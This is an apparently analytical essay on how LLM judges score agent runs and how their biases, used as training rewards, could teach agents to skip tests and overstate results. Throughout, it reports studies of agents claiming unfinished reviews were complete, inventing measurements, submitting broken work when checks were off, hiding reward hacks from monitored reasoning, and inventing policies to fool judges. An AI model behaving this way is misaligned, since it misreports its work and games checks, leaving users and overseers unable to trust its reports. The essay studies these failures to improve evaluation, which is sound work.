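Many judges of agents score a run as a whole and need no combining rule, but their instructions can still lead them to penalise a failure that the agent fixed. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) chooses among runs with a judge whose prompt lists "Minor/Recoverable Issues: Minor penalty". A judge that followed this literally would choose a clean run over an otherwise equal run with a repaired failure. The judge in *Counsel* gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each step contains an error. It doesn't see later steps, so it can't take a repair into account, and ranking runs by their number of flagged steps would penalise the repaired ones.

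*OSWorld-Pro* treats repairs more favourably. It marks a subgoal as completed at the step where the agent first fully achieves it in its final attempt, so the agent doesn't lose credit for earlier failed attempts. The headline score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so a run with a fixed failure counts the same as a clean one.

Its guidelines for human annotators even give more credit to checks that find something. A check normally doesn't count as progress, but it can if it shows that the previous approach was wrong or changes what the agent does next. The failed leap-year test in the fixed run would therefore count as progress, while the passing one in the clean run generally wouldn't. It's less certain that the model judge applies this rule, because its prompt includes a question about progress but no explanation of how to treat checks. The best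 judge scored 75 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators on progress, compared with 94 for a second human. On completion, which determines the headline score, the judge scored 94 and the second human 98.

Other developers train judges on the results of software tests, and the judge has to learn from those results how to score a repaired mistake. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model on about 100,000 coding transcripts to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the agent had resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The clean and fixed runs would both have the label "yes", so the training doesn't directly punish a repair. The model could still learn to score repaired runs lower if they fail the tests more often in its training data, and some deduction would then be justified.

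The overall results don't show whether the deduction is the right size. Shum and colleagues report that their model's scores differed from actual success rates by about 5 percentage points on average for two agents. But a judge can be well calibrated over all runs while scoring some kinds of runs too low and others too high. Suppose half of the runs that score 0.80 contain a repaired mistake, and 90% of those are correct, while only 70% of the others are. The judge would look perfectly calibrated at 0.80 even though it scored the repaired runs 0.10 too low.

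Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a judge to write an analysis before its verdict. The judge first learned from a stronger model, which compared a successful and a failed run on the same issue and described the mistakes in each. Before training, the judge accepted nearly every run and identified only 51 of 14,704 failures. After learning from the descriptions, it identified 62% of the failures but accepted only 67% of the successes. After further training that rewarded it only for verdicts that matched the software tests, it accepted 85% of the successes and identified 64% of the failures.

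The intermediate drop may have occurred because a judge taught to list mistakes starts to reject runs in which the agent had already fixed them. Or the judge may have learned to expect more failures than the test runs contained, since the descriptions came from equal numbers of successes and failures, whereas two-thirds of the test runs were successes. Hu and Chong did not examine which successful runs the judge rejected.

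*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, found that repairs also differ in quality. Its benchmark defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest harmful action that the agent does not undo, so a mistake that the agent reverses doesn't count as one. A run succeeds if it meets every criterion for the task, with no general deduction for recovering from an error.

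They restarted agents from points after an uncorrected mistake in 619 failed runs. Without hints, the best agent recovered in 24% of these cases. When a mistake had spread from one application to another, agents often corrected only the visible symptom, and in 67% of attempts they never returned to the application where it began. In one task, an agent invented charges instead of looking up the real ones and put the false figures in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

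A judge that sees only the corrected post may therefore have some reason for doubt. But these rates come from runs that had already failed, so they don't show how reliable repairs are in general. The evidence for a repair is much stronger when the agent fixes a fault and the same test then passes, as in the fixed run.

None of these four agent projects appears to report how judges score repaired runs and error-free runs that reach the same outcome. Mohammadi's paired design comes closest. Some of its inserted faults leave the final outcome intact, but the agent doesn't find or fix them.

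### Does a longer transcript help or hurt?

Finding and fixing a fault takes extra steps, so a preference for longer transcripts could offset a penalty for the failure. Judges often prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken replies in a conversation, model judges favoured longer replies by 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for humans. Advani also attributed the AppWorld results to judges taking longer sequences of calls as a sign of success.

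*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found something similar in a benchmark for judges of agent runs. The judges tended to treat more tool use as more helpful, and they often gave an agent credit for retrying after an error, even if it repeated exactly the same failed call. Such a judge might give the fixed run extra credit for its second attempt. But it might give the same credit to an agent that reran the failed leap-year test without changing the code, so the judge's errors wouldn't cancel out in every run.

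*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test for agent transcripts, which pads a run with redundant steps and measures how often a judge prefers the longer version, but it reports no results from this test. In the equivalent test on ordinary text, a small Qwen model preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%), so this judge usually recognised padding. It might still prefer longer runs when the extra steps look useful.

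A long run can also count against an agent, sometimes for good reason. In *WorldBench* (2026), the success rates of nine agents generally fell as their runs got longer, particularly beyond the usual length of a successful run. A judge with no other evidence would be right to trust a long run less, but it has much less reason to do so when the transcript shows why the run was long and that the final test passed.

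Repairs can also cost the agent points by making the transcript too long for the judge to score reliably. Shum and colleagues found that a judge limited to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) could score only 12.5% of their coding transcripts, so correct but long solutions effectively dropped out of the selection. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the share of issues resolved by the runs it selected rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. *Aligning Agents via Planning* also found that judges' accuracy fell sharply on transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than chance. These limits wouldn't matter for a short task like date parsing, but in long projects each repair makes the judge more likely to reach them.

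### Charging for effort or for the fault

A judge could have a legitimate reason to prefer the clean run, since the fixed run took more time and computing power. A penalty for extra effort should depend on the extra steps, whatever they contain. An agent that ran two unnecessary tests, both of which passed, should lose about as many points as one that spent the same effort on a repair. If the judge is penalizing the revealed fault instead, the penalty depends on the error message and remains when the runs are equally long.

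*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that spreads a length penalty across the steps of a maths solution according to how much each step contributes to the right answer. A step earns credit only if it makes the model more confident in that answer than any earlier step did. Under a similar scheme, a failed test that led an agent to the right fix could earn credit, while a repeated check that added nothing would not.

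In contrast, *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) gives each incorrect thought in a maths solution a negative reward, even when the final answer is right. The penalty grows with the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, so the penalty for a repaired mistake is largest on problems the model can usually solve.

*OSWorld-Pro* reports effort separately from the completion score, as the average number of steps an agent spends on each subgoal it completes. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 4.9 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 9.9, although the two completed all subgoals in nearly the same share of tasks. Users can then decide how much the additional steps matter, which they can't do if a judge combines effort and correctness in one score. A researcher who compared only the combined scores for the clean and fixed runs might also conclude that the judge penalized the revealed failure when it actually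 penalized the extra effort. Separating the two requires a third run that delivers the same function and is as long as the fixed run, but in which every test passes.

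## What happens when these scores are used to train agents?

When a judge's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the effect of each score depends on how it compares with the scores of other attempts at the same task. A score of 0.80 can make similar attempts more likely if the agent's other attempts scored lower, or less likely if they scored higher.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made this comparison in groups of eight attempts, using a common training method known as GRPO. If attempt i has the score rᵢ, its training signal is:

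signalᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive signal makes what the agent wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative signal makes it less likely.

### Four attempts at the date-parsing task

Suppose an agent attempts the date-parsing task four times, producing the clean, fixed, candid and untested runs. The judge that gives untested work too much credit scores them 0.83, 0.83, 0.10 and 0.80, the illustrative scores from the earlier test example. Their mean is 0.64 and their standard deviation is 0.312, so the signal for the candid run is (0.10 − 0.64)/0.312, or −1.73.

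The table also shows the signals from a calibrated judge and from the grader's own leap-year test. The judge gives the untested run 0.60, and the test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Run | Score from the over-crediting judge | Resulting signal | Signal from a calibrated judge | Signal from the grader's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.83 | +0.61 | +0.81 | +1.00 |
| Fixed | 0.83 | +0.61 | +0.81 | +1.00 |
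| Candid | 0.10 | −1.73 | −1.64 | −1.00 |
| Untested | 0.80 | +0.51 | +0.03 | −1.00 |

Training with the over-crediting judge reinforces the untested run almost as strongly as the two runs that deliver a working function. The calibrated judge discourages the candid run nearly as much as the over-crediting judge does, which is reasonable because the judge has good evidence that the function is broken. But the calibrated judge barely reinforces or discourages the untested run. Most of the harm therefore comes from the extra credit for the untested run, and only a little from the treatment of the candid one.

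The signal applies equally to everything the agent wrote in a run. In the candid run, training discourages the faulty table of month lengths, the test that exposed it and the honest reply by the same amount. Training can separate good decisions from bad ones only by comparing many runs. Here, three of the four attempts include a leap-year test, and their signals average −0.17, compared with +0.51 for the attempt without one. On balance, training on these four attempts discourages the agent from running the test. With the calibrated judge, the two figures would be −0.01 and +0.03, so the agent would learn almost nothing about testing.

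With a different mix of attempts, training can teach the opposite. On an easy task, an agent might pass its tests in three attempts, scoring 0.83 each time, and skip the test in a fourth, scoring 0.80. The untested attempt gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58. On a hard task, the agent might skip the test in three attempts, scoring 0.80 each time, and find a failure it can't repair in a fourth, scoring 0.10. The tested attempt then gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58.

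These signals are identical, even though the scores differ by 0.03 on the easy task and 0.70 on the hard one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Without that division, the low-scoring attempts would get −0.02 and −0.53. In practice, chance variation in a judge's scores would often hide a gap of 0.03, but usually not one of 0.70.

An agent that can tell easy tasks from hard ones could therefore learn to run tests it expects to pass and skip those it expects to reveal a failure it can't fix. Its transcripts would still contain many tests, and nearly all of them would pass.

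Training on selected runs has a similar effect. A developer who kept only the runs that scored above 0.70 would train the next agent on the clean, fixed and untested runs, with no examples of candid reports.

### Saying less about a failure

An agent that cannot fix its function can still avoid the low score that the candid run received by running the test but saying less about the failure, or by skipping the test.

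Under a step judge, an agent may not gain much by leaving a failed test out of its reply, because the test stays in the transcript. When Advani had honest closing messages rewritten to claim success, two judges each changed their verdict on 24% of the runs. If a changed verdict raised the score from 0.10 to 0.83, a false claim would raise the candid agent's average score to about 0.28, compared with 0.80 if it skipped the test. This comparison is rough because the 24% comes from customer-service conversations. An outcome judge doesn't see the failed test, so the agent would gain much more by leaving it out of the reply.

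There is good evidence that training can teach a model to say less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

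The drop in hacking-related words therefore didn't mean that the model was hacking less. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking in the other run. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and continued cheating.

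A judge that lowers a score because the agent wrote "the leap-year test still fails" puts similar pressure on what the agent writes. However, Google's model was concealing misconduct, while this agent only failed to fix a bug and reported it. Google also measured what the model wrote about its hacks, not how often it checked its work, so the result doesn't show that training makes agents skip tests.

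### Leaving out the test

Ryan Greenblatt suggests in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that training also teaches agents to avoid revealing failures. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks whose results a program could not easily check, and the agents often stopped early and reported that they had finished. In one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the work without mentioning this in its report.

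Greenblatt noticed that the parts the agents left out were usually the harder ones, which they were more likely to get wrong. He tentatively guessed that reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check had rewarded agents for skipping parts where they might clearly fail, and for not saying so. The hard-task example shows how this could happen. The attempt that includes the difficult part produces visible evidence of failure, while the attempts that skip it produce none, so a judge that doesn't detect the omission scores the incomplete attempts higher.

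His evidence is his own experience using the models and impressions from other people, and he didn't have access to the models' training. He also notes that his use of agents is unusual and probably makes these problems more common. Agents that are closely supervised on ordinary software tasks should have fewer of them.

He offers other explanations too. Opus 4.5 often declared a task complete just before it would have run out of context, the amount of text it can consider at once. Training may have taught it to finish early because longer attempts lost points or ended before the work was done. Such training would also make an agent skip difficult parts, even if the judge treated found and unfound failures equally.

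*Why do models task game* studies agents that make unfinished work look finished. One of its cases is closer to avoiding a test. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a script that would check every Python file in a project for type errors and block the release if it found any. The project already contained 258 such errors, and in 69 of 100 attempts the agent didn't fix them. Usually, it wrote a script that checked only the files in the current change, so the release could go through.

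This agent ran a check, but it chose one that wouldn't reveal the failure. The untested agent in the date-parsing task does the same if it suspects a problem with leap years and tries only ordinary dates. The experiment shows that a trained model sometimes behaves this way, but it doesn't show what in the training led to this.

### Training against a judge that reasons

A more capable judge might leave less for an agent to exploit. Liu and colleagues examined this for single replies to ordinary instructions, such as requests for creative writing. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring, while others scored immediately. The researchers then trained other models to write replies that the small judges scored highly.

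Small judges that reasoned and small judges that didn't differed much less on a fixed set of replies after their own training than before it. But they had very different effects on the models trained with them. Models trained with non-reasoning judges got rising scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge began to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from the gold-standard judge as well.

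Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had learned to refuse a request for breaking a usage policy, invent a policy to fit the request, and then assess their own refusal as appropriate. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative-writing benchmark, a model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

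The researchers had already added a rule to the gold-standard judge's prompt to guard against manipulative replies. They also tried giving the non-reasoning judges a list of criteria written by the gold-standard judge, but models trained with those judges still scored poorly with the gold-standard judge.

So accuracy on a fixed set of examples, the usual way to evaluate judges of agents, may not show what agents will learn from a judge. The fixed set contains the kinds of mistakes that models made before training, while training pushes agents toward whatever the judge overrates. A reply that includes a favourable assessment of itself resembles an agent's claim of success, which the judges in Advani's study often believed. Agents also wouldn't have to discover anything as elaborate as an invented policy. They already end some runs confidently without testing their work, and training would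 only have to make such runs more common.

The models in this experiment had no tools and couldn't test their work, so it can't show whether reasoning judges would make agents test more or less often. The models were also fairly small, and a stronger judge from late 2026 might not be fooled by this trick.

### How agents report their work now

If training had taught agents to skip checks and say little about the gaps, we would expect confident reports of incomplete work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, tested for this with a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. Its file reviews included looking for security problems and deciding whether software was ready for release. All the files fit within every model's context. The instructions asked the agent to explain what its review had covered and did not encourage cheating.

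A file counted as read if the agent received even one line that appeared in no other file in the collection. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports from those runs, about 53% falsely claimed a complete review and about 28% didn't mention the gap, making 80.4% misleading overall.

The 12 models differed in how often and how they misled the user. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs, but it never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made false claims in 10% of its incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 66%. GPT-5.6-luna disclosed the gap in 3 of its 78 incomplete runs.

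An unread file is like a missing test, because an agent can't find a fault in a file it hasn't opened. The researchers planted defects in the collections, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. Agents instructed to delegate part of the work to other agents covered more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

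Other tests found much less of this behaviour. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents small repositories, each with a correct solution, a shortcut that made the work look finished and a hidden check. Parikh tested 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from OpenAI and Google, each did so twice.

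Parikh also compared each agent's final message with its record of commands. He counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, didn't mention a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did. The false claims about tests are the closest of the three to the untested run, but he doesn't report them separately.

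Twelve runs are too few to show that a behaviour is absent. An agent that takes the shortcut 20% of the time has about a 7% chance of never taking it in 12 runs. But the difference from OverclaimBench is large enough that the tasks probably explain part of it. Parikh used small repositories and one-line instructions, while OverclaimBench required agents to work through whole collections of files. This fits Greenblatt's impression that the problems mostly appear on larger tasks.

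The newest models seem to have improved in some respects. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

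A model can therefore cheat less and still leave more out of its reports. Developers who measure only cheating would miss the increase in omissions, which matters to a user who needs to know what is unfinished.

### Why these rates don't show that judges are the cause

None of these tests compared agents trained with different judges. They show how finished models behave, and several influences other than the judge could produce the same behaviour.

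Training on rewards from automatic tests could make claims of success more common without any judge having believed a false one, because successful runs usually end with such claims. In the last column of the table above, the grader's test ignores everything the agent says. The clean, fixed and untested runs all end with "The function is repaired". The clean and fixed runs each get +1.00 and the untested run gets −1.00, so the signals for runs with this claim add up to +1.00. The only run that admits a failure gets −1.00.

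The same test strongly discourages the untested run, which gives the agent a reason to check its work, at least for faults the test can detect. An agent trained this way might test carefully but still claim success too readily. Rates of false claims alone can't distinguish it from an agent trained by an over-crediting judge.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, is another possible cause. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* argues that this stage strongly affects how Gemini models behave in safety tests, and is therefore a promising place to intervene. If the examples included confident summaries of incomplete work, a model could learn to write such summaries before a judge scored any of its attempts.

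The software around a model also matters. In another of Parikh's tests, a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI, and in all six in OpenCode, another coding tool. With so few replies, some of that difference could be chance, but the model's training was the same in both tools, so any real difference must come from the software. The instructions that made GPT-6.2 mention more obstacles in Codex also worked without retraining.

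Some failures may also be due to limited ability. An agent that has opened 40 files may lose track of the three it missed and sincerely report that it read them all. The files in OverclaimBench fitted in the agents' context, so the agents could have read them all, but they may not have kept an accurate count.

To show that a judge's scores caused a change in an agent's behavior, a researcher needs something like Google's comparison run without the pressure on the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general way to measure how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common. If the trait is an agent's habit of testing its work, a method like this could separate the effect of the judge's scores from that of, say, a penalty for long transcripts. Outsiders would still need access to the training runs, and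 developers don't usually publish which judges scored which tasks.

### Reflexes or pursuit of reward

Another objection is that agents may skip work and overstate their results out of habit, not to earn a reward. On this view, the agent repeats behaviour that scored well in training, even where it serves no purpose. An agent pursuing reward would instead work out what its judge can see and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

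Some of Greenblatt's observations fit the reflex view. The agents often got around his instructions not to stop early, but when he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they immediately said that they hadn't. An agent trying to deceive him would have had an obvious reason to lie. Greenblatt suspects that the behaviour comes mostly from a mixture of learned habits, so he and those who raise this objection may not disagree much.

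Despite this objection, an over-crediting judge could still teach an agent the habit of skipping difficult tests, even if the agent never considers that a judge exists. The formula for the training signal doesn't include what the agent wants or believes. Training reinforces whatever the agent did in the attempts that scored well, which could include skipping difficult tests.

But whether an agent skips tests by reflex or in pursuit of reward does affect what it will do later. If it skips them by reflex, it would probably also skip them for a user who checks everything. If it is pursuing reward, it would probably test more when it expects its judge to notice missing tests.

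*Why do models task game* found evidence for both views. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its work and leave it as a draft. The developers had temporarily switched off the automatic test that enforced both requirements. In one run, the agent met the time limit by spoiling the dashboard's appearance, noted in its reasoning that the checks wouldn't catch this, and submitted the work as ready.

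The researchers restarted this run many times from a point just before the decision. When they added a message that the test was active again, the agent stopped submitting the spoiled dashboard. A similar message that the test was still switched off had little effect, so the agent was responding to what the checks would reveal, not just to a reminder about the test. Runs like this were rare, occurring in only 2 of 77 attempts.

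Researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B to write a script to check for type errors and told it that a grader would examine its work. The more the grader was going to examine, the less often the agent took a shortcut. The widest review included the agent's command history, which is similar to what a step judge reads.

In another task, the agent had to guess a secret number but could cheat by reading the file that contained it. When the researchers said that a grader would review its log of guesses, it cheated about as often as before, and in 26 of the 45 runs where it cheated, it put made-up data in the log. When they said that a grader would review all its commands, it cheated much less. It evidently considered which evidence the grader would see and whether it could fake it.

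Partial credit also affected how often an agent cheated. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a function that passed six tests, one of which was wrong, so an honest solution could pass only five. The agent cheated more often when passing five tests earned nothing than when it earned five-sixths of the reward. A judge that gives the candid run almost nothing, even though that run got two-digit years working, may create a similar incentive to cheat.

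In other runs, the agent didn't seem to be trying to avoid having a failure discovered. In one of the dashboard runs, the tool for measuring loading time had become unreliable, and DeepSeek v4 Pro convinced itself that its work would meet the limit on a better machine. When the run was restarted from a point before the decision, the agent submitted the work as ready 73 of 96 times. After a message that the automatic test was active again, it did so 55 of 57 times. In such cases, it often reasoned that the test could settle whether the work met the limit and that it would keep working if the test failed. An agent mainly trying to avoid the discovery of a failure would have held the work back.

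The same study found that 20 models rarely planned in their reasoning to deceive when they wrote misleading final reports. In one case, DeepSeek v4 Pro never measured a loading time but reported one that was under the limit. It invented such figures in 38 of 100 repetitions. Before reports like these, a model's reasoning often contained little more than a note that it was about to summarise its work. The researchers suggest that such reports may be a habit learned in training because they scored well with the models that gave the rewards, though they didn't trace the habit to any training run. Either way, a developer who searched the agents' reasoning for plans to deceive would miss many of these reports.

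## Which changes to the judge or the record reduce the difference?

Giving untested work too much credit and punishing repaired faults too heavily are errors that need different remedies. The table lists five changes that could help, the error each one addresses, and what researchers have measured so far.

| Change | Error it addresses | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The grader runs its own tests | Both | How often the selected work is correct, and agreement with human labels |
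| The record or the rules expose missing checks | Over-crediting | Pass rates, and how many failed runs judges accept |
| Developers derive the rubric from runs with known outcomes | Mainly over-crediting | How many failed runs judges accept |
| A separate reward for honest reports | Neither directly, but it encourages disclosure | How often models admit misbehaviour |
| The grader scores only the final state | Over-punishing of repaired faults | Agreement with human verdicts |

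None of these studies measured how much judges penalize an agent for revealing a failure. Measuring this would require scoring paired transcripts, with and without a failed test, before and after the change to the judge or record, and no study appears to have done so. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it can rise for unrelated reasons. If a new prompt helped a judge reject runs in which the agent had plainly given up, the judge would be more accurate, but the score gap between runs that show a failed test and runs with no test could stay the same.

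### Letting the grader run tests

A grader that runs a leap-year test on all four functions gives the candid run the same result as the untested run, and the clean run the same result as the fixed run. Good tests are hard to get for tasks that don't come with any.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a model to write tests. They had a coding agent attempt each issue in SWE-bench Verified 26 times, then compared ways of choosing one attempt per issue. A judge that read the transcript and the code change chose a correct repair for 42.8% of issues. Choosing by the results of the new tests and the project's existing ones reached 43.7%, and combining the judge with the tests reached 51.0%. The maximum possible was 64.4%, the share of issues for which at least one of the 26 attempts was correct.

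The combined method keeps the attempts that the judge ranks highest, then drops those that do worst on the project's existing tests. Each remaining attempt gets one point for every new test it passes, plus the judge's score, which is between 0 and 1. One extra passed test therefore outweighs any difference in the judge's scores.

Combining new tests with the judge's preference limits the effect of a biased judge but doesn't remove it. In the date-parsing task, a new test with a leap day would put the fixed run above the untested run, even if the judge preferred the untested one. But if the judge had already excluded the fixed run because of its earlier failure, the new tests could not restore it. And if none of the new tests included a leap day, the two runs might tie, and the judge's preference would decide between them.

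The generated tests were often poor. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct repairs from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Many failed to reproduce the bug or rejected the correct solution. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect repairs and failed correct ones.

Jain and colleagues also found that, in one failed run the judge accepted, it gave the most attention to passages in which the agent praised its own work, including the line "Ensured edge cases are handled". Removing the agent's commentary from the record might keep it from misleading the judge, but would also remove information that is useful on average. When they trained a judge without the agents' thoughts, its success at choosing repairs fell slightly, to 41.4%, and without any of the transcript it fell to 37.6%.

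These agents and judges date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Newer judges can run code to check an agent's claims. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to examine 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects, from the initial idea to the final report. It can also open the agent's code, logs and data. These abilities help it detect faults such as a report that describes a method the agent never used.

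Experts labelled 50 of the runs using a list of 45 failure patterns. The new judge's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.53 for Claude Opus 5 reading only the transcript in a single call. The new judge found 81% of the patterns the experts had marked, while Claude Opus 5 found 64%. A larger share of the patterns the new judge reported were also correct, so it did not find more faults merely by reporting more of them.

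The new judge also had a detailed rubric, had to cite evidence for every fault, and had to redo analyses that failed an automatic quality check. Fei and colleagues did not test these features separately, so running code may account for only part of the improvement. Detecting hidden faults better should reduce over-crediting, but the study doesn't show how the judge treats faults that the agent repaired.

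Running tests requires a working copy of the software for every run, which takes substantial resources for some tasks and is impossible for others. Where it is possible, writing more tests can help more than generating more repair attempts. With 16 attempts per issue, Jain and colleagues chose a correct repair for 47.6% of issues. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

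### Making a missing check visible

The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* lists errors and failures as things to look for, but not checks that the agent left out. It also allows only two verdicts, success and failure. A developer could change the record, the list of things to look for, or the allowed verdicts.

Changing the record can also widen the difference. In one set-up in *FormalJudge* (2026), the judge receives a structured summary of each tool call's status, such as "FAILED", with the error message. For the date-parsing task, this summary would highlight the failed test in the candid and fixed runs but not the missing test in the untested run, because a tool call that never happened has no status. To show that gap, the summary would need an entry such as "leap day: not tested". Markers helped models find missing lines in *AbsenceBench*, so such an entry might also help a judge, but whoever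 writes it must first think of leap days.

Better evidence supports giving the judge a list of checks. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day. Each of the 100 tasks has specific checks, 566 in all. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director who must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agrees. A judge model rules on each check, and a run passes only if it meets them all.

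Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs without the checks and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge with the checks had failed. In 47% of the cases where a model accepted a run despite a failed check, its explanation didn't mention the problem. In another 39%, the model described what the agent had done and approved of it. In the remaining 14%, the model recognised the problem but accepted the run anyway.

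A list of checks can therefore direct the judge to things it would overlook and set a standard it might not apply by itself. Both could matter when judging the untested run, because the judge might not think of leap days, or might think of them and decide that testing ordinary dates was enough.

The comparison relies on the judge with the checks to identify failed runs correctly. Its verdict matched the agreed verdict of two human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs, and in the other eight it was too lenient. But many of the checks concern promises, permissions and confidences, so the effect may be larger or smaller for missing software tests.

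*CoworkerBench* also lets the judge call a check undecidable, and the run then gets no score. The judge must quote evidence for its rulings, and a program confirms that the quotations exist. An undecidable verdict on the untested run would avoid presenting a guess as knowledge.

Leaving untested attempts unscored would also change what an agent learns in training. In the earlier example of four attempts at the date-parsing task, the over-crediting judge gave the three attempts with a leap-year test an average signal of −0.17, and the untested attempt +0.51. If the untested attempt gets no score, it has no signal, and the signals for the other three become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, which average zero. Training on this group would no longer discourage testing, but it wouldn't encourage it either.

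On a leaderboard, however, an agent could raise its average by leaving its weakest work impossible to verify, because those runs would go unscored. Developers would have to report the share of unscored runs alongside the scores.

### Giving no credit without evidence

A stricter rule treats missing evidence as failure. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for 114 long tasks that combine a graphical desktop with a command line. The judge breaks each required product into several conditions, then opens files, views images and runs commands to check them. It gives no credit for a condition it can't verify itself.

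Pass rates for four GPT models were 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points lower under this judge than under one that saw only the final products. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 53.5% to 33.3%. This judge also read the transcript, searched for faked evidence and gave a zero to any run that contained it, so the evidence rule may not be the only cause of the drops.

In the earlier test example, such a rule might score untested work at 0.10, the same as work that failed its test, although 60% of untested work is correct. An agent that runs the test and delivers its work unchanged has an expected score of 0.60, so testing would raise its expected score by 0.50. A developer could reasonably use the 0.10 score for untested work as a reward to encourage testing, but shouldn't report it as the probability that the work is correct.

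The rule can still favour concealment if admitting a gap loses too many points. *WeaveBench* often requires screenshots as evidence, and its instructions forbid agents to fake them. An agent that can't take a screenshot may leave a note explaining why. Li and colleagues call this option penalty-free, but the instructions also tell the agent to "accept the points loss". That loss is enough to fail the run, because a missing required product limits the score to 0.7 and a run needs 0.8 to pass.

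Under pass/fail grading, an honest agent that leaves out a required screenshot cannot pass, while an agent that fakes one passes if the judge doesn't notice. Average scores treat the honest agent better because they give it partial credit. If an undetected fake earns 1.0, a detected fake earns 0 and an honest omission earns 0.7, faking has a lower expected score than honest omission when the judge detects more than 30% of fakes.

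Fakes and other shortcuts accounted for 35% of 1,735 failed runs by three leading models. Li and colleagues conclude that an honest omission should get its own score, high enough to make it a better choice than a plausible fake.

### Tests written for show

The main objection to rewarding visible tests is that agents may write weak ones. Suppose an agent replaces the test in the earlier example with one that passes 95% of correct work and 90% of faulty work. A pass is then very weak evidence that the work is correct, since 57 of the 93 pieces that pass are correct, or 61%, compared with 60% of all the work. But a judge that gives 0.83 for any passing test and 0.10 for any failing one would give this agent an average of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for an agent that delivered the same work but used the better test. A strict rule against untested work could therefore just shift the over-crediting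 to badly tested work.

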